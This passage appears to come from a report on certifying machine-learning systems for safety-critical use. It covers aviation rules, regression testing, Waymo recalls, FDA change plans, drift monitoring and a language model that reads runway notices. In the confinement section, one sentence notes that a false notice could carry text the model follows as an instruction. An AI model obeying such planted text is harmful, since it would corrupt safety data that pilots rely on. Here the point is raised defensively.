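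So each approach needs part of the other. Hawkins and colleagues combine them in AMLAS, where verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and separate arguments about the data and training justify confidence in those results. SAE International and EUROCAE may be closer to the FAA than the dispute suggests. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, their committee called its draft performance-based and treated safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. But the committee was describing its own draft, and the FAA may still think the thresholds get too little weight.

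The FAA has also explored basing safety arguments on an item's properties without prescribing a development process. Any approved item should have three *Overarching Properties*. The written intent must capture what people want, the item must do what the written intent requires, and anything else in the item must not cause unacceptable harm. In an FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway, using arguments built from explicit premises. The third property is the difficult one for a network. The toy network's bright-surface quirk was an extra function of this kind, and nobody knows how to list all such functions in a full-sized network.

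### Approving demonstrated competence

Regulators license pilots after training, examinations and a flight test, without inspecting their neurons. Some people would treat learned software in a similar way. The 2025 study of train drivers discussed earlier makes human performance the key to approving driverless trains. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, uses a model of an attentive driver to help decide which collisions a system should be able to prevent. The driver in that model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

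This approach gives the public a standard it can understand, suits tasks that nobody can specify, and avoids demanding more of a machine than of the person it replaces. Yet a human licence rests on little direct evidence. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flight time. By the failure-free rule, 1,500 hours without a fatal mistake show only that the pilot's rate of such mistakes is probably below one in 500 hours, and a rate near that limit would be far too high for an airline.

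Examiners can accept such a short test because they already know a great deal about people. A candidate who lands well in rain will almost certainly recognise a fuel truck on the runway, even though nobody tested for that. An examiner can't make that inference about a network, and the evidence on whether networks and people fail on the same pictures is mixed at best. Licensing one network also means licensing every copy of it, so an unusual blind spot that would endanger a few flights in a human pilot would be present in every aircraft in the fleet.

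The comparison with pilots favours software in some respects. A frozen network can be tested for far longer than any pilot, including on emergencies too dangerous to fly, and fatigue doesn't affect its performance. Whoever adopts this approach should therefore set a much larger test than a person would face. Pilots are also accountable for how they use their licences. One of the principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is to avoid personifying AI and to keep accountability with the people who design and develop it, which counts against giving the software itself anything like a licence.

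### Two meanings of "the same standards"

Industry and pilots both ask for AI to meet the same standards as everything else in an aircraft, but they disagree about what this requires. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, argues that regulators should evaluate AI by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model, and that AI should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also asks for equal standards, but it concludes that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

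The manufacturers are right that the permitted rate of accidents shouldn't depend on the programming method. But the same evidence may not be enough for a network, because it lacks the low-level requirements and readable code that DO-178C relies on. The pilots' position would rule out most of the networks people want to use for vision. Their position is defensible for a system that steers the aircraft, but seems too strict for one that draws a box around a runway the pilot can already see.

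### Where aviation stands in December 2026

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, on a scale separate from the design assurance level. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a person and Level 2 as cooperation, where the system may act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, the system may operate with little or no human intervention. A runway finder that draws a box for the pilot would be at Level 1. One that steers while the pilot supervises would probably be at Level 2, with a design assurance level near A.

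The European rules are still a proposal. EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't permit learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain offline and release updates through a controlled process.

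In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a third version of its concept paper, the guidance that applicants can use until the rules are finished. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Comments on it closed on 12 August. EASA is not yet prepared to approve everything the paper covers. A pilot trainer quoted by Halldale says that before 2035 EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A, where people can still override the system.

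ED-324/ARP6983 remains unpublished. The committee had aimed for June 2026, after a first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are listed for June 2027, so early users may have to work without them for months. EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the delay makes that worry look reasonable.

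The first issue will also be limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to design assurance level C, so developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels, and that EASA won't accept learned components at those levels at first either.

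The runway finder therefore has no standard route to approval if it steers the aircraft down to the runway. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give one channel a lower assurance level because an independent channel guards against the same failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. A team that wants in-service experience would have to start by using the finder to display the box on the screen.

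### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace started with an even more modest function, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker describing how Collins approached the FAA says, "We started small". A conventional algorithm can calculate the best altitude, but it takes a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The FAA classified the function as level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

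No existing guidance explained how to show that such a network complied with the rules, so Collins and the FAA used an *issue paper*. This is the FAA's way of settling a novel question for one project without writing a general rule. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it began with a white paper from Collins covering:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
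- where the training data came from, how Collins selected them and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, meaning the evidence that would satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the agency's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network needed no less assurance for being only one part of a larger piece of software.

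Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel machine learning can be certified under existing processes, given enough supporting data. The Collins project is good evidence of that for functions like this one. Three features made it much easier than the runway finder.

Collins had a trusted algorithm that computes the answer, so engineers can compare the network with it on as many inputs as they like, much as others compared the collision-avoidance networks with their table. This comparison is not possible for a network that finds corners in photographs, because nobody can compute the correct corners for an arbitrary photograph.

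The pilot is also a realistic safeguard here, because they usually have minutes to consider a suggested change of cruising altitude, can check it against other information and lose little by ignoring it. None of this is true during the last seconds of a landing.

Finally, DO-178C sets only 26 objectives at level D, compared with 71 at level A, and requires structural coverage only from level C upwards. The steps that don't work for learned software are largely the ones a level D project can skip. The agreement shows that a regulator and a manufacturer can settle on evidence for a neural network, but in this case they didn't have to find a replacement for the hardest parts of DO-178C.

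That was probably the right place to begin. The FAA's roadmap favours low-criticality functions first, so that it can learn from real projects before writing general rules, while EASA has preferred to write the framework first. The FAA's approach gets a product approved sooner and tests the evidence on a real product, but what it learns from a cruise-level adviser may not help much with a camera. EASA's approach gives applicants earlier notice of what to expect, but nobody knows whether some of its objectives are achievable until somebody tries to meet them. If the two regulators end up asking for different evidence, manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice.

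### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

Road vehicles have standards that aviation still lacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument from developers. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many hazards and questions that the case has to address but sets no minimum level of driving performance, so two conforming cars could differ considerably in safety. The UN rules rely more on outside checks. Under Regulation No. 157, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that combines a safety case, audits, tests and reports from vehicles in service.

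A safety case for medical software can rely more on measured performance. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal pictures without a doctor interpreting them. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those who didn't. A trial of this size was enough because an error rate of around one in ten was acceptable and patients can be screened again. It would be far too small to show that a system meets a limit of one failure in ten million uses.

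The EU AI Act applies across industries. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The version adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed amendments in 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

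These dates don't directly govern an aircraft's runway finder, because the Act applies to civil aviation mainly through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law, which requires future aviation rules to take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to meet that obligation, so a European team working on a runway finder has to watch EASA's timetable more closely than the Act's.

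## Keeping the approval valid after release

Suppose a regulator approves the runway finder for drawing a box on the pilot's screen. The evidence for the approval covers one set of weights, one type of camera and the airports as they were at the time. The pictures and the way pilots use the network's answers change over time, even though the network doesn't wear out.

Some changes, such as brighter runway edge lights, only make pictures unfamiliar, but others change the right answer. If an airport closes the first 300 metres of a runway for repairs, the near corners of the usable runway move, though the picture may look almost the same. Labels made for that runway before the closure are then wrong, and retraining on them would teach the network the wrong position.

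The camera also ages, so its lens gets scratched and its pictures slowly lose contrast. Replacing it can change the pictures suddenly. Pilots who have seen hundreds of correct boxes may look out of the window less, which weakens a safety case that relies on them to notice a wrong one. EASA warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates, and that people may trust them too much or too little.

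### Fixing one fault and causing another

An engineer who changes the brightness threshold in the hand-written runway finder knows that the change can affect only pictures whose surface brightness lies between the old and new thresholds, and can concentrate retesting on those. After a network is retrained, nobody can list the pictures that are unaffected.

Suppose the team adds snowy pictures to the training data, retrains the network, and runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 approaches, none of which it used to develop either version. The old version fails as often as in the earlier example.

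| Condition | Approaches | Old failures | Fixed | Newly broken | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Rain or dusk | 3,000 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Snow | 2,000 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 10,000 | 47 | 34 | 11 | 24 |

The new network fails about half as often on this test, but it also fails on 11 approaches that its predecessor handled. To find these regressions, the team has to compare the two results for each approach. The totals of 47 and 24 failures alone would be consistent with any number of regressions from 0 to 24. A useful measure is

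*regression rate = approaches that only the old network got right / all approaches that the old network got right*

which here is 11/9,953, or 0.11 per cent.

The update may make the system worse in service. The failure rate, weighted by the same mix of weather as before, rises from 0.056 to 0.12 per cent, because most landings are in clear weather. At the northern airport, where a fifth of landings are in snow, the rate falls from 0.43 to about 0.2 per cent. The same release could therefore suit one airline and not another. But the increase depends heavily on four clear-weather approaches. If retraining made no real difference in clear weather, all four changes would be for the worse one time in 16, so the team should test more clear-weather approaches before deciding.

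Someone should also examine each of the 11 regressions, because one that puts the box on a taxiway matters more than several that are a pixel over the limit. Even a test with no regressions in 10,000 approaches would show only that the regression rate is probably below about one in 3,300.

### A release that drove past school buses

In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had a regression in a complete driving system rather than a single network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles, but the feature caused this problem only after an August release changed how the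 software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Testing before release could probably have found this fault. Meeting a stopped school bus is a foreseeable situation with a clear rule, and testers could have run the old and new releases through the same simulated encounters. The simulation would have had to continue after the car first stopped, with the bus behaving realistically enough to trigger the mistaken prediction. If the fault appeared in one encounter in 100, then 300 varied encounters would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

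It isn't clear that the fix worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the original fault is gone. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. The later incidents may have a different cause.

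### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Because Waymo's cars ran dated releases, its engineers could tell when the behaviour began and which cars had it. This is much harder with a model that keeps learning in use, as the networks in NASA's F-15 did. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical weights would soon have different ones. Test results would apply to weights that no aircraft still had, and investigators might be unable to reproduce a failure unless the aircraft had recorded its weights when it happened. A runway finder that learned from pilots' corrections would also learn from the incorrect ones.

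Regulators have therefore started with *frozen* models, whose parameters stay fixed until somebody installs a new version. EASA's proposed rules and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 both leave out learning during operation. This restriction matters little when the change is slow, as with new runway lights, because developers can retrain the model on the ground and test the result. It is a much more serious limitation when an aircraft is damaged, the situation the F-15 networks were meant for, because a new version would come too late.

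### Changes agreed in advance

Frozen models still need updates, and a full review of each update could delay a safety fix for months. The FDA lets medical device manufacturers avoid these reviews with a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

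Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three things that a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease in pictures from one model of camera, and expects clinics to buy another. It might proceed as follows:

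1. *Describe the change.* The company will retrain the software to accept pictures from the second camera. The disease, the patients and the users will stay the same.
2. *Fix the method.* The plan states how the company will collect and label the new pictures, which patients it will keep out of training, and how it will retrain. It also sets pass marks, such as detecting at least 85 per cent of cases on each camera, and says how the company will release the update and inform clinics.
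3. *Assess the impact.* Retraining might make the software worse on the original camera, so the plan includes a test for regressions there.
4. *Get the plan authorised.* The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application.
5. *Carry it out.* If the retrained software passes every test, the company documents the results and releases it. If it fails, the plan gives no permission to release it.

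A plan like this wouldn't let the company start detecting a different disease, which would need a new submission.

The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which Yoo (2025) dates to 18 August, follows one from December 2024. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance explains how the FDA reviews plans under each of its three main routes to market, and what labelling and quality-system duties apply. It also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

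The arrangement is sensible, but the FDA is authorising software that nobody has trained yet, so much depends on the tests in the plan. If each update is allowed to detect one percentage point fewer cases than the last, detection could fall by ten points after ten updates, so the company should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally authorised. Like any team that retrains after studying its failures, the company also needs fresh test pictures for later updates. The plan can't cover faults that nobody foresaw, so monitoring has to find them.

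### Watching for drift

EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the runway finder, the procedure might be:

1. *Record each approach.* Keep the pictures, the reported corners, any alarms from the runtime monitor, the weather, the software version, the camera's serial number and what the pilot did.
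2. *Work out the right answers afterwards.* The aircraft's recorded path and the surveyed position of the runway show where the corners should have been. Engineers should check a random sample of landings as well as those with alarms, or they will miss errors that raised no alarm.
3. *Compare the results with the approval evidence.* Look for changes in the pictures, the alarm rate and the size of the errors, separately for each airport, camera type and software version.
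4. *Act on limits set in advance.* People who are under pressure to keep a service running are badly placed to choose the limits after something has gone wrong.

The separate comparisons in step 3 matter because overall figures can hide a local problem. Suppose the monitor normally rejects 2 per cent of approaches and the fleet makes 5,000 approaches a month. Engineers would expect about 100 rejections, give or take 10, and might investigate at 130. If new lights double the rejection rate at an airport with 100 approaches a month, the fleet's total rises only from 100 to 102. The airport's figure rises from two to four, but four or more would occur in about one normal month in seven. After six months, the airport would have 24 rejections instead of 12, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. Drift in a small part of the operational design domain can therefore go unnoticed for months unless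 engineers also inspect the pictures.

The team could agree on these responses:

| Finding | Response | Who to tell |
|---|---|---|
| More alarms at one airport | Label and inspect a sample of its pictures | The developer and the airline |
| Errors above the limit in one condition | Remove that condition from the operational design domain | Pilots, all airlines using the system and the regulator |
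| A dangerous error that could recur anywhere | Switch the system off in every aircraft | The same people, immediately |

The law sets some deadlines for reporting safety problems to regulators. US vehicle manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. In the EU, aviation organisations must report a serious occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it.

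### Floods and closed lanes

Restricting where a system operates is usually faster than repairing it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 cars while it worked on a permanent fix.

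Testing could very probably have found this fault before release, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly. A simulated flood on a fast road, with a requirement to stop, would have been enough to reveal the error.

Roadworks have been harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zones, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving both times. In June it released software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car near them. It began to return to freeways on 25 June.

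Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the resulting recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and that staying off freeways is the only remedy so far.

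Roadworks are common, so pre-release tests could have revealed the general weakness, but cones, signs and vehicles can be arranged in too many ways to test them all. By October, Waymo also had recordings of the spring incidents to build tests from. The software may have improved on layouts like those while still failing on later ones. If so, replaying the old incidents would have made the software seem safer than it was.

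Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. By the failure-free rule, it would take about 139 days without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the next fix had cut that rate to a tenth, assuming the same mileage and independent incidents. The cars can't gather that evidence while they stay off freeways, so the case for returning will have to start with simulations, closed tracks or supervised driving.

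### One fault in every car

A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA concluded from the incident that similar ones had probably happened already. If a human driver had done the same, the police could have inferred little about how other people drive.

Suppose a fault appears in one school-bus encounter in 1,000, and each car meets one stopped bus a week. A fleet of 3,000 cars would pass a bus illegally about three times a week, while a single driver with the same fault would do so about once in 19 years. The incidents can also cluster, as they did when seven cars entered the Bay Area roadworks on one day.

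Such a fault can exist and not show up in crash statistics at all. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers even though every car in it has the same dangerous fault.

A shared fault is also easier to correct. Waymo changed where its whole fleet could drive within a day of the flood, and updated every car with the school-bus fault in under two weeks. Nobody can retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But an update can spread a new fault just as fast, so developers often release new software to a few cars first. If 150 of the 3,000 cars received the faulty release, they would pass a bus illegally about once every seven weeks instead of three times a week. The developer, however, would have to wait about 20 weeks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault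 at least once. Because a staged release limits the harm from a rare fault but is slow to reveal it, developers still need to test for regressions in simulation before any car gets the update.

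## Assuring general-purpose models in safety-critical work

The runway finder takes one kind of input and gives eight numbers. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from a broad collection of data and can attempt tasks that nobody trained it for specifically. The best-known kind is the *language model*, which takes text, and often pictures, and generates text. Some of the same difficulties arise with *end-to-end driving models*, which turn camera pictures directly into a path for the car, and with *robot policies*, which turn pictures and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the leading language models can already do most of the basic tasks in an early robotics test.

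An airline might use a language model to send runway closures to the runway finder. Airports announce closures in short notices whose abbreviations and odd phrasing are hard to handle with hand-written rules. The model would read each notice and fill in a form with the runway, the length closed at each end, and the start and finish times. A mistake could move the landing point into a construction site.

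### Different answers to the same question

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *zᵢ* for every possible token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum over all tokens of exp(z / T)*

The model then picks a token at random with those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Developers choose *T*, the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "300" with a score of 2 and "800" with a score of 1. The model writes "300" 73 per cent of the time when *T* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *T* is 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, it always writes the token with the higher score. Sampling is useful for writing stories, but a notice reader does not need it, so its developers should turn it off. If the wrong number has the higher score, the model will then be wrong every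 time, but the fault will be easy to reproduce.

Answers can still vary with sampling off, because of rounding. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can reverse the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores, and every later token depends on that choice. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large language model 1,000 times with sampling off. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that the group size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. Engineers who run a fixed copy of a model on their own hardware can therefore largely remove this kind of variation. If they use a model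 over the internet, they also have to make sure that the provider doesn't replace it with a version they haven't tested.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove. No measure of the distance between sentences works as well as pixel differences do for pictures. "Runway 27 closed" and "runway 27 not closed" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "First 300 m of runway 27 unusable" and "runway 27 landing threshold displaced 300 m" share few words but move the landing point by the same amount. Testers can write groups of notices with the same meaning and check that the model fills in the form the same way for each. In a 2023 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, changes in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small by today's standards, and current ones are probably much steadier, but a developer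 would have to measure this on the intended task.

### Guessing

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, in confident prose, because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this tendency with difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer:

*guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)*

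Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates listed, at 4 per cent, followed by the much smaller LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, so how much a model knows is evidently a poor guide to whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know.

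The rate can mislead if people read it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest. The first gives about 15 wrong answers and the second gives two. The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, would be about 60 for the first model and 48 for the second. But the second is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, and in safety-critical work the ratio is usually far higher than that.

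Artificial Analysis (2025) says models guess partly because ordinary tests don't penalise wrong answers, which rewards them for attempting every question. Developers can choose a model that declines to answer more often, or penalise wrong answers in their own tests.

These figures don't estimate how often a model would misread a notice, since the model can read the facts in the notice instead of recalling them. But some notices are incomplete, so the airline's testers should include notices that omit the length of the closure and count how often the model fills in a number anyway.

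### What confinement restores

An assessor can do little with a model that accepts any request from any user. Once engineers restrict the model to one task, much of the earlier work becomes possible again.

They can create an operational design domain by putting ordinary software around the model. That software might accept only official notices in English, for airports on the airline's routes, and insert each one into a fixed request that users cannot edit. The domain is still wide, because a notice can contain almost any text. Someone able to issue a false notice could include a sentence that the model follows as an instruction.

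Requirements can be easier to write for the notice reader than for the runway finder. Two people can read a notice, agree on the correct form, and have a program compare the model's form with theirs field by field. This doesn't work if the task is to "tell the pilot what matters for this landing", because nobody can list the right answers. Instructions to a robot are similarly incomplete. For example, "put the cup on the shelf" leaves out that the robot should not knock off the glasses already there.

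The failure-free testing rule applies unchanged, with notices in place of landings. Two cautions matter more here. Airports often reissue the same notice with new dates, and these copies don't count as independent trials. General-purpose models learn from enormous amounts of published text, so the test notices should be newer than the model's training data. Crashes per mile mean the same for a car driven by an end-to-end model as for any other car, because the count doesn't depend on how the software works.

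Engineers mostly cannot prove properties of the model itself. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, while large language models commonly have hundreds or thousands of times as many. But engineers can prove properties of the code that uses the model's output, such as that it never places the landing point outside the surveyed runway, whatever the model writes, or that a robot's motor controller never exceeds a set speed or force.

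A monitor can check that the runway exists and that the closure is shorter than the runway and ends after it starts. It would reject a 3,000-metre closure on a 2,500-metre runway but accept 800 metres in place of the 300 in the notice. When a form fails a check, the system can show the pilot the original notice and switch off the runway finder for that runway. An end-to-end driving model may output only a path, with no intermediate labels to check, so the monitor has to compare the path with obstacles found by a separate detector.

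Confinement doesn't by itself make such a model approvable in aviation, even though EASA's draft guidance now reaches beyond supervised learning.

### An agenda for systems that contain foundation models

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that contain foundation models. Their main proposal is to use the model as an assistant and have other software check its output wherever correctness can be stated formally, rather than require the model itself to be trustworthy.

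The foundation model would first turn sensor data into a *symbolic world model*, a record of objects, their positions and how they relate. Planning software then works from this record instead of the pixels. Each boundary between learned and ordinary software gets a *contract*, which lists the conditions the learned part needs and what it should output when they hold. A contract for a pedestrian detector might require a certain sensor quality. If that condition holds, the detector should output a position and an estimate of its uncertainty, and otherwise an explicit "unknown". Testers can measure which objects and relations their tests have covered, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

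At run time, a monitor switches to a simple safe controller, as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers derive the monitor's logic from formal analysis and use tests near known failures to help set its thresholds. Zheng and colleagues note that thresholds set this way rest on empirical evidence and carry no formal guarantee.

The weak point is the step from pixels to the record. Uber's car in Tempe kept such a record, but it was wrong, and the car killed a pedestrian. The record helped investigators reconstruct the failure, which would have been much harder with an end-to-end model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the symbols. Relying on the record also makes the system less tolerant of unusual conditions. If the record has no term for the shape of a clearing in a forest, the planner can't use that shape to find a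 runway under snow, even if the network could.

### Writing tests and watching for danger

Language models are already useful for building tests, where a mistake is less dangerous because people or programs can check the result before anyone relies on it. Zheng and colleagues describe two examples. In TARGET, a language model translates a traffic rule into a small formal language, a program checks that the translation is valid, and a search finds a suitable stretch of simulated road and fills in the details. In SAFE, the model reads accident reports, including their sketches, and extracts who was involved, how they moved and the conditions. The tool then rebuilds the crash in a simulator so that testers can vary it.

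Both methods help with conditions that a developer forgot but somebody else wrote down. A tool like TARGET could have produced a test for stopped school buses from the traffic code, and one like SAFE could have produced tests with jaywalkers from ordinary crash reports. Neither supplies a hazard that no document describes. A translation can also be valid but wrong. A checker will accept "stop within 10 metres of the bus" in place of "stop at least 10 metres from the bus" if both are well formed, so someone still has to compare the test with the rule. Requirements that a model proposes after reading documentation need checking too, and Zheng and colleagues would treat them as hypotheses for a verifier to check.

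Using a language model to watch for danger in real time is more ambitious. The model might identify a fuel truck on the runway as a danger even if nobody had listed fuel trucks as a hazard. One obstacle is that language models can be too slow. In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues at Stanford proposed a two-stage design for robots. A fast check compares each scene with earlier experience and flags anything unusual, then a slower language model determines whether it calls for a fallback. While the language model runs, the controller moves the robot only in ways that keep the fallbacks available.

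This is a sensible way to gain time, but the slow stage is poorly suited to be the monitor that a safety case relies on, because it is a language model and probably the most complex component on board. It is better used as a second monitor alongside a simple one, where it can request a go-around but never cancel one.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A current example of confinement combined with gradual approval comes from medicine. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues first acne prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate cases. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

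ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can only select from preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. Whatever kind of model Nolla uses, this design would also suit a general-purpose one, because a wrong prescription could do no more harm than the most harmful treatment on a short list.

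The company's plan, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes it, has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription independently before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
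| 3 | The rest | One reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Until the pilot ends |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the company reports patient numbers and outcomes to the state each month.

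Utah has waived some of its own rules for a limited time but has not approved the product. Under the state law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*, taking part is not an endorsement or approval, and the state may remove a participant immediately for breaking the rules. Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, the FDA plans to leave AI prescribing tools largely alone for now.

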